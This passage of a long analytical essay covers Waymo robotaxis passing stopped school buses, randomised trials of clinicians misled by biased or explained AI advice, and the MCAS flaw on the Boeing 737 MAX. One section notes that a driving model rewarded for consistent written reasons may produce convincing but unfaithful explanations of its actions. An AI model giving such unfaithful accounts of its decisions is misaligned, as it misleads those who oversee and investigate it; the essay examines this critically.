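In their letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers pointed out that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's assurance. In one of them, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the update was not working. That was premature, because Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, so the cars involved may not have had it yet.

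The later violations are much stronger evidence because every car had it by then. In early December the district also lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, and the district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. Waymo refused to stop driving during school bus hours. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

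The fix may still have helped. The district had been recording about 1.5 violations a week before the fix. It recorded five more between the fix and 12 January, bringing the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. If about three of those weeks were school holidays, the old rate would have produced about eight violations, but the difference could easily be chance.

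NHTSA now says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The weekly rate may still have fallen after the fix, because the later count covers many months and the earlier one only three. NHTSA's statement also suggests that the public record is incomplete. If its count includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must include at least 20 later ones, but only about seven later violations in Austin are public. The agency keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

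Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true, because a citation requires both a camera or witness and a decision by the police. In Austin, where every bus has cameras, a lack of citations through the autumn would be good evidence of improvement, but Bot Mutiny could not check Waymo's claim. NHTSA uses a recall query to assess whether a remedy was adequate, and it had published no conclusion by mid-November 2026.

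### How two functions combined into a fault

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which manufacturers report a defect. Its cars have a function that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. The 20 August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, a car would sometimes stop correctly for a school bus, calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

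The function that avoids blocking buses predated the fault and became dangerous only when the prediction software changed. Engineers can miss such a fault if they test the changed part by itself. The fix prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way.

This fault probably explains only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone counted 19 violations from 19 August. Atlanta's schools have counted nine since May, so Blad's figure covers months before the August release. The recall also describes cars that stopped or slowed and then drove on, but the Austin transport director said that some did not stop at all. If the cars were passing buses for several reasons, fixing this fault would not prevent all the violations.

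### Recalling software

When a manufacturer recalls ordinary cars, it writes to the owners, who take their cars to a dealer for repair. Waymo owns all its cars and had updated every one 23 days before it filed the recall, so it had nobody to notify and no car had to leave the road.

The recall still put the cause, the dates and the number of vehicles on the public record, and it committed Waymo to a specific remedy that NHTSA could later examine. Without it, outsiders might have known the fix only as one of many updates. NHTSA had to raise the matter. On 24 November, the head of its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to file one, after also reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. When the company announced the recall, it said its fixes were sufficient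 and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

A company can remedy a fault by changing how its fleet operates, without new code. In a recall of 3,791 vehicles in 2026, Waymo told NHTSA that it had made operational changes on 20 April as an interim remedy. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive into closed motorway construction zones at speed, and NHTSA (2026) recorded another interim change while Waymo developed the software. The Austin district had asked for this kind of change until a proper fix was ready, and Waymo has since made such changes for other faults.

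On the form, the manufacturer also states what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. For a bad weld the figure might be 1 percent, but Waymo reported 100 percent. When a human driver misreads a stop arm, the driver in the next car may still get it right. Waymo's cars ran the same software, so if one car mishandled a situation, any other car in that situation would probably mishandle it too. The error continues until someone changes the code, no matter how many times it has happened.

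Corrections spread in the same way. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days. Austin's district installed its bus cameras in 2024, and violations by all drivers have since fallen from 10,000–12,000 a year to just over 7,000, but this large improvement depends on thousands of people each changing a habit.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

One violation had a different immediate cause. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence in its preliminary findings:

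1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other cars passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out.
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

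By SAE International's definitions, the automated system decided to go, since remote staff only advise. The agent answered a question about the bus and did not order the car to move. But the car had waited for the answer, so in practice the answer seems to have determined what it did. Engineers had decided earlier how much a single answer from a remote agent should count.

A hypothetical example shows why that choice matters. Suppose the car's software estimates an 80 percent probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. After an agent answers "No", the probability is still about 7.5 percent. A car programmed to move only when the risk of breaking the rule is at most 1 percent would stay where it was. A wrong "No" may send the car towards a child, while a wrong "Yes" only delays it until the bus leaves. Waymo could therefore require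 a second agent to confirm a "No", or keep the car still whenever its own sensors indicate that the signals are active.

The agent made a mistake, but blaming the agent alone would create another moral crumple zone. Waymo decided what its staff are asked, how they are trained and what they can see, and it let the car act on the reply. It is therefore accountable for the arrangement even if the agent was careless. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the criteria by which the car or remote staff decide whether to pass a stopped bus, and to explain the decision behind each violation. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about remote assistance across the industry, according to School Bus Fleet.

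Remote staff can also do things that a car cannot. On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. She had minor injuries. The NTSB found that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and that a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. This is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash.

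### Who gets the ticket

Texas law requires the driver to stop for a school bus, but in Austin the citation goes to the car's registered owner, which for these cars is Waymo LLC, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. A contractor screens the camera footage, and the school district's police confirm the violation before the citation goes out by post. The 2015 city ordinance behind this system works for driverless cars because the police do not have to identify a driver. Atlanta's police have also cited the company.

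Each citation costs $300, according to School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, so 24 come to $7,200. Suspending service during bus hours would have kept the cars off the road for just over eight hours every school day, which would surely have cost Waymo far more. The fines were therefore useful as a record of what the cars did, but gave the company little financial reason to suspend service.

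Fines seem to work better on human drivers. The district had issued more than 7,000 citations, and its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, said that about 98 percent of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. He cited this in reply to anyone who thinks 24 violations is a small number. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets many more stopped buses than one person does. But all the cars run software from the same company, which knew about the earlier violations, so it is reasonable to expect the fleet to learn from them as one driver would.

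Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. He suggests penalty points for automated fleets. After enough violations, a company would have to stop operating or exclude the conditions that cause trouble from its operational design domain. A fixed number of points would eventually stop any large fleet, however carefully it drove, so the limit would have to be a rate per encounter. State legislatures would probably have to write such a rule, since federal law sets standards for vehicles and leaves the regulation of drivers to the states, as Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad.

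### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Nobody outside Waymo can calculate that rate yet. The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they do perhaps ten times worse. If both figures cover the same period, Waymo's 24 violations were about 0.3 percent of the 7,000 in Austin, and its cars were worse than the average driver only if they made up less than 0.3 percent of the traffic that met stopped buses. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each car has encountered a stopped bus, but the answer is not public.

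Waymo's evidence on crashes is more favourable. The company says its cars have 80 percent fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, 91 percent fewer that cause serious injury and 92 percent fewer that injure pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Its cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. Such comparisons depend on where the humans drove, because city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways. People also do not report many of their minor crashes. These problems could shift the percentages, but they are unlikely to account for reductions this large. However, the figures are the company's own, and they count only crashes, so they do not include cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

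Waymo also compares individual crashes with a model of a human driver. In Santa Monica, its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. The company says a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so the lower speed would be a benefit. But the comparison seems to assume that the human would have been driving as fast as the car was before it braked. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a double-parked SUV might already have slowed down. NHTSA is examining how the car should behave near schools.

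### Why 275 million miles are needed

Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are so rare. Take a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the US average in the early 2010s. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

P = e^(−rn)

To be 95 percent confident that a fleet's rate is below r, we need a distance so long that a fleet with rate r would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a death. Setting P to 0.05, or 1/20, gives

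n = ln 20 / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Even if nobody had died in Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles, that would not have been enough to show that the fleet was safer than the average human driver, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as that driver would have had an 11 percent chance of the same result. With a single death, showing this would take about 435 million miles.

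Reaching 275 million miles would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The human average includes drunk drivers, old cars and fast rural roads, so beating it is a modest achievement for a new car in a city. The formula also assumes that deaths occur independently, but a fault shared by a whole fleet could cause several in a short time.

The test also assumes that the fleet's software stays the same. The faulty release was in wide use from mid-September until Waymo began replacing it on 5 November, which at two million miles a week is only about 14 million miles. Koopman argues that if a fault is new, miles driven on earlier software are weak evidence of safety, since they did not predict it. Those miles still provide some evidence, because most of the system carries over from one release to the next, but no release will be in use long enough to pass the test by itself. Injuries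 are a more practical measure than deaths because they are much more common.

By the same formula, if Waymo's cars encounter n stopped school buses without a violation, we can be 95 percent confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such encounters, that would be about 1 in 1,000. Peña says Waymo's cars have thousands of school bus encounters a week. If most of those involve stopped buses, the company could show within weeks how well a fix works, and it could publish the result.

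### Whether a good average excuses a repeated violation

A reader replying to Koopman argues that if automated cars are much safer overall and worse in a few rare situations, the result is fewer deaths and injuries, and that most human drivers break traffic rules every day. Waymo's Vishay Nihalani told Good Morning America, "I don't think people should expect perfection." The numbers give the reader's argument considerable support. NHTSA counts 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023. Even if illegal passing caused all of those deaths, 42 million violations a year would mean about one death for every 12 million violations. A few dozen violations by Waymo would then add very little risk. Taking the cars off the road at bus hours might even increase injuries if passengers switched to cars driven by people.

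The opposing argument is that an average can excuse a violation only if the benefit requires the violation. Here it did not, because waiting for a school bus takes a minute or so and does not make a car worse at avoiding crashes elsewhere. Koopman suggests that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid stopped buses. The risk falls on children who have no say in it and who learn to cross because traffic is supposed to stop. Simpson and Müller's condition about the risk to each person also supports this argument.

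The first argument is stronger on whether to keep the fleet running, and the second is stronger on this rule. Waymo's crash record is a good reason not to ban its cars, and it makes a shutdown at bus hours harder to justify. But it does not justify rejecting the requested shutdown without adopting a narrower safeguard. By December 2025, Waymo had the district's videos and knew that violations were continuing after its fix. Further violations were foreseeable from then on, and whether Waymo was to blame for them depends on whether it took reasonable precautions while it looked for the remaining causes.

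## Explanations of machine decisions and whether they help people

NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decision behind each of its school bus violations. Engineers can point to a written rule or a logged number if one settled the decision, but they need separate methods to estimate what influenced a neural network's decision. Most of the evidence on whether such explanations help people comes from medicine, where researchers can give clinicians advice with and without an explanation.

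### How the explanations are made

The most common explanation of a machine's decision about a medical image is a heat map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations, and 20 of those studies used Grad-CAM, a heat-map method.

Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score y. Its last convolutional layer, a stage that looks for patterns across the image, produces several coarse grids of numbers. Each grid A_k records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM calculates how much y would rise if the numbers in a grid rose slightly, and averages the result over the grid to get a weight α_k. It then adds the weighted grids together and drops negative values:

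heat at position (i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(i, j))

Software enlarges the result and lays it over the X-ray in colour. Bright areas are where the network found patterns that raised the score. The map does not show what those patterns were, so a bright collarbone could mean the network responded to a fracture, low bone density or something else nearby.

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the score. The method called SHAP borrows its formula from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Take an invented model with two inputs:

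| Fever | Cloudy area on X-ray | Pneumonia score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20% |
| Yes | No | 40% |
| No | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | 90% |

For a patient with both signs, SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Fever adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 30. The cloudy area adds 30 or 50, so its share is 40. The starting score of 20 plus the two shares equals the patient's score of 90. A related method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's output for similar cases.

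These shares show which inputs moved the score, but not how the inputs interact. In the example, fever counts for twice as much when the X-ray is cloudy, which the average of 30 doesn't show. The shares also depend on the starting point, here a patient with neither sign. LIME can give somewhat different weights when it draws a new set of copies.

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have altered the decision. For example, if a hypothetical model reports pneumonia when its score is above 60 percent, one counterfactual might be that without the patient's fever, the score would have been 50 percent and the model would not have reported pneumonia. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it again without the fever. But removing the cloudy area from the lung image would also have changed the result, so someone has to choose which counterfactual to display. A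 counterfactual that is true of the model also may not hold for the patient. Paracetamol would lower the fever, and therefore the score, without curing the pneumonia.

### Whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed. Nobody can judge faithfulness just by looking at the explanation, because a heat map that highlights the lungs will seem right to a doctor whatever the network computed. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* states that a plausible heat map "does not establish faithful reasoning".

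*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple test. The researchers replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but guided backpropagation, another popular method, kept producing crisp outlines of the object even though the network could no longer recognise it. Its maps depended more on the edges in the image than on the network's decision. Failing this test is strong evidence that a method is unfaithful, but passing it does not prove that the method is faithful.

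A better way to test an explanation is to change the suspected cause and see whether the output changes. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or not. An analysis suggested that the model was responding to blue and purple markings on the skin. The researchers confirmed this by drawing such markings on generated images of plain skin.

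### The experiment with a biased model

A faithful explanation still has to be useful to the person who sees it. The US Food and Drug Administration had called for medical AI to be as transparent as possible, in the hope that clinicians who could review its reasoning would notice when it was wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

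Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged the first two cases without a model's advice, to establish a baseline. In the next six, they saw a model's estimates, which were reasonably accurate in three cases and deliberately biased in the other three. In the ninth, they saw advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. A random half of the clinicians (226) also saw heat maps that explained the model's estimates, and the other 231 did not.

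| Model's advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – | – |
| Accurate | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate, with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased, with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the accuracy points that clinicians lost to the biased model. The confidence interval for that effect runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped a little or done slight harm. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no model.

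These heat maps seem to have been faithful to the models. One biased model gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over, and University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows its map for a patient without pneumonia. The map highlights bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour's explanation is that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". The map helped clinicians see that the highlighted area was in the wrong place, but to catch the error they also had to infer, without its help, that the model was using age, and then discount its score.

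The clinicians in the experiment answered a survey rather than treating patients, the bias was deliberately extreme, and the only explanations were heat maps. Despite these limits, the experiment was a fair test of whether clinicians would spot a flawed model once they could see what it relied on, because the flaws were unusually large and visible.

### Trials since 2023

Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Higher trust is an advantage only if it falls when the advice is bad, and only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two of the six reported an improvement and two reported harm. In one of the studies that reported harm, clinicians followed the system in 86 percent of the cases it had been set up to misclassify. Most of the 51 studies they reviewed were small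 and at high risk of bias, so these counts are a rough guide.

Experiments on heat maps show the same imbalance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays before and after seeing a heat map and the system's diagnosis. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the system was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students.

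Newer systems explain their answers in sentences. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were each given 20 cases. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses, or its answer with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the group working alone and 7.2 above those who saw the answer with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors.

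The figures give only weak support to that conclusion. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80 percent of cases against 75), which could account for part of the gain. In the cases where its accuracy did not differ between formats, the reasoning had no significant effect. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed it 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 25.0 to 30.6 percent for those who saw the bare answer, so the reasoning did not make them more resistant to errors. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong, radiologists followed it in 94.0 percent of cases, slightly more than when both were right. They seem to have judged the answer and paid little attention to whether the reasons were correct. Radiologists shown the list of five did worse still, following its top answer in 63 to 80 percent of the cases where that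 answer was wrong.

Citations can serve as an explanation too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing a system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. After seeing the system's answer, they changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. When a physician was right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

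These last numbers are small, and physicians who already found the system's answer convincing may have rated its sources more favorably. Their reliance on sources was also reasonable, since the system was right 93 percent of the time when a source supported its answer and 66 percent when none did. People find it hard to disregard a usually reliable cue when it misleads, so better sources may raise average accuracy and still leave people vulnerable to the remaining errors.

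If clinicians cannot recognise bad advice, designers could try to hide it from them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. The researchers used known diagnoses to identify the model's wrong predictions. They showed these predictions to some clinicians and showed others the message "the model defers to you" instead.

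| For conditions the model got wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the model's wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. They may have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. A real system would do worse, because it would not have the correct diagnoses to determine which predictions to hide.

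Training does not fully protect people from wrong advice either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still scored significantly lower than those who received correct suggestions. Medical experience gives some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations led lay people to defer more to the system, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

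The more promising designs make people think before they agree. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which users often accepted wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to deliberate. The two designs with positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review had a similar aim. One slowed the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations, like opposing sides in court. Both take up a clinician's time, and neither would be of use for a decision that a machine makes in milliseconds.

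### Models that people can read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score, instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

Rudin's central argument is that any explanation simpler than the model must be unfaithful to it in some cases. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. One that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor does not know which patients those are. Rudin adds that many explanations reveal too little even when they are correct. She shows two almost identical heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky"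 and the other the label "flute".

Critics of readable models usually object that they are less accurate. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) reports that researchers have turned trained networks into robot control programs that people can read and verify, but that these programs typically lose the performance that was the reason for using a network. If an opaque model does miss fewer cancers than a readable one, many patients would sensibly prefer it.

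Rudin replies that this trade-off is largely a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. On Florida data, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She argues that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. A readable model also helps its developers find mistakes in the data, and correcting them can make the model more accurate. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples and display the closest matches.

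The reply is convincing for a system like AI Clinician, which works from such tables. It is weaker for cameras and lidar, since nobody has found a short list of rules that recognises pedestrians. A network that compares image parts still relies on a learned measure of similarity, which is hard to inspect. Clinicians may not find the comparisons useful either. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image at hand than with comparisons to typical examples.

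A readable model probably helps most before anyone uses it. A reviewer who found a rule that gave patients over 80 a high pneumonia score, regardless of how their lungs looked, could have it removed. In the 2023 experiment, each clinician had to detect such a rule alone, seeing one patient at a time and with only a heat map as a guide. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) likewise argues that verifying systems is a more reliable way to make them safe than explaining them, and cites evidence that explanations can make users worse at detecting errors.

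### Driving models that state their reasons

Some developers of end-to-end driving networks now train them to produce written reasons for their decisions. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, which the company described in 2025, takes in camera video and produces a short explanation along with a planned path for the next few seconds. The explanation might be that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is stepping onto a crossing. Nvidia trained the model on examples that link each manoeuvre to causes visible beforehand.

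Nvidia also tests whether the model's written reason matches the manoeuvre. Software converts the planned path into simple actions, such as braking or turning left, and extracts the intended action from the written reason. The model scores 1 if the two agree on both speed and direction, and 0 if they differ or the software cannot interpret the text. Nvidia used this score as a reward in further training and reported that consistency improved by 37 percent.

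The test detects a model that writes "stop" while planning to accelerate, but it cannot establish that the stated reason caused the action. If a car braked because of a shadow and the text gave a pedestrian as the reason, the text and the planned path would still agree. Rewarding agreement could even make the text more convincing without making it more faithful.

The method that exposed the skin markings would be a stronger test here. Engineers could remove the pedestrian from a recorded scene and run the model again. If the car still brakes, the pedestrian was probably not the reason, unless something else in the scene, such as a red light, was enough to stop it. They could also replace the written reason with a contradictory one and see whether the path changes. If it never does, the text plays no part in making the decision.

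There is no agreed test of explanations that a regulator could require. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of systems that explain themselves and found that most approaches were still concepts and that the field had no standard way to evaluate the explanations.

### What a user, an investigator and a court need

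A clinician has to decide quickly whether to accept a recommendation. The trials suggest that a full account of the model's reasoning is poorly suited to this. It may be more useful to know when the advice is likely to fail, for example because the patient differs from those in the training data. A robotaxi passenger needs even less information, since she has no decision to make.

A crash investigator has more time and needs to see the sequence of events. In Tempe, the NTSB relied on the full record of how the system's labels changed, and a heat map of any single moment would not have shown the pattern. Temel likewise criticises LIME and SHAP for explaining one output at a time, when a robot makes many linked decisions each second.

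His own proposal is to have a robot record the evidence, the alternatives and the reason for every decision as it makes them. In one simulated case, a warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log gives the collision risk as 0.70 and traces the decision to a lidar scan. It also records that the robot would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. Such records would also help where no doctor sees a decision before it takes effect, as in Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals.

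The record of each decision takes up 2 to 5 kilobytes, and Temel estimates that six months of full records from 100,000 robots would exceed 30 petabytes before compression. He tested the design only in simulation and estimated the scores of the rival methods without running them. His measure of success checks only whether the log contains an action, alternatives and a reason. If a network mistakes a worker for a shelf, the log will record a shelf but not the cause of the mistake.

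A court has to decide whether someone failed in a duty and who should pay. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, argue that the answer depends partly on how well a medical system explains itself. They start with an "Oracle", which gives a diagnosis and no reasons. Let p be the probability that the Oracle is right, L the full cost of liability, and s the share of L that a doctor pays if she follows a wrong diagnosis. Her expected costs are then

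agree: (1 − p) × s × L

disagree: p × L

Agreeing is cheaper on average whenever p is greater than s / (1 + s). If the doctor would pay half (s = 0.5), agreeing is cheaper as long as the Oracle is right more than a third of the time. At 90 percent accuracy, disagreeing costs her 18 times as much as agreeing. Wei and colleagues fear that doctors would follow such a system to protect themselves, even against their own judgement. The model exaggerates this pressure because the doctor in it has no information of her own. If her examination clearly contradicts the Oracle, the Oracle may be much less likely to be right in that case than its average accuracy suggests.

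The opposite extreme is an "AI Colleague", which explains its conclusions as well as a doctor would. The doctor using it is liable both for accepting a wrong diagnosis and for rejecting a right one, because the explanation should have let her tell the difference. Wei and colleagues measure diligence and the quality of explanation on scales from 0 to 1. If the system is right 70 percent of the time and its explanations are mediocre (0.5), checking each diagnosis reduces the doctor's liability only if her diligence is above 0.81. With perfect explanations, a diligence of 0.5 is enough. They conclude that good explanations encourage independent judgement.

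This conclusion rests on their formula's assumption that better explanations make doctors better at catching errors. The 2023 experiment found no reliable sign of that. A court that made the same assumption could hold a doctor liable for an error that most of her colleagues would also have missed, which would make her a moral crumple zone. Wei and colleagues suggest a fairer standard when they ask whether another practitioner in similar circumstances could have identified the error. Experiments like the one in 2023 could supply evidence on that point. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the system's output and the final decision. If hospitals did this, the records would also help a court see whether the system had changed the doctor's mind.

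Wei and colleagues argue that a manufacturer could be solely liable if an explanation misdescribes what its system did and misleads a diligent doctor. But they observe that once a system is accurate enough for certification, explanations benefit the manufacturer by shifting responsibility to the doctor. A company would then have a reason to display explanations whether or not they help anyone.

*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) argues for joint accountability, in which everyone involved in a decision has to justify their own part in it, instead of a choice between blaming the doctor and blaming the manufacturer. Explanations help these people share information but do not settle accountability by themselves. Sharing information is a more realistic use for a heat map than expecting every clinician to catch every error. If one clinician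 notices that a pneumonia model is highlighting collarbones and reports it, the developer can correct the model for every hospital that uses it. This works only if someone at the hospital and someone at the developer have a duty to act on the report.

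## Aircraft systems that act without the pilot

Unlike the clinicians in the experiments on explanations, who had time to weigh a machine's advice, a pilot may have only seconds or may be unconscious, so safety depends on limits that engineers set beforehand. Two aircraft systems, MCAS and Auto GCAS, move the controls themselves. A third, ACAS X, gives airline pilots instructions for avoiding another aircraft, and the pilots do the flying.

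| System | What it does | How a pilot can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS, original version | Pushes an airliner's nose down when the wing seems close to stalling | With a switch, but the system could start again five seconds later |
| Auto GCAS | Pulls a fighter jet up just before it would hit the ground | With an override |
| ACAS X | Advises a climb or descent when another aircraft is too close | By not following the advice |

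### One sensor and a repeated command

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

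The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), traced the danger to a combination of design choices. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. A pilot could stop this by pressing a switch that moved the stabiliser back, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser by another increment, regardless of its position. If the pilot's corrections were smaller than these increments, the difference added up until pulling on the control column could no longer hold the nose up.

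Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's sensors, and nobody had noticed. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

Most airline pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash, because Boeing had not described it in their manual. An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped them. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have this alert, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display.

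Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. This safeguard was weak because pilots had to recognise the problem among several simultaneous warnings and act in time. The second crash came four months later. In its final review, the FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Uber's design in Tempe would not have met a similar requirement.

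### What each new limit prevents

Boeing made three main changes to MCAS:

| Change | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
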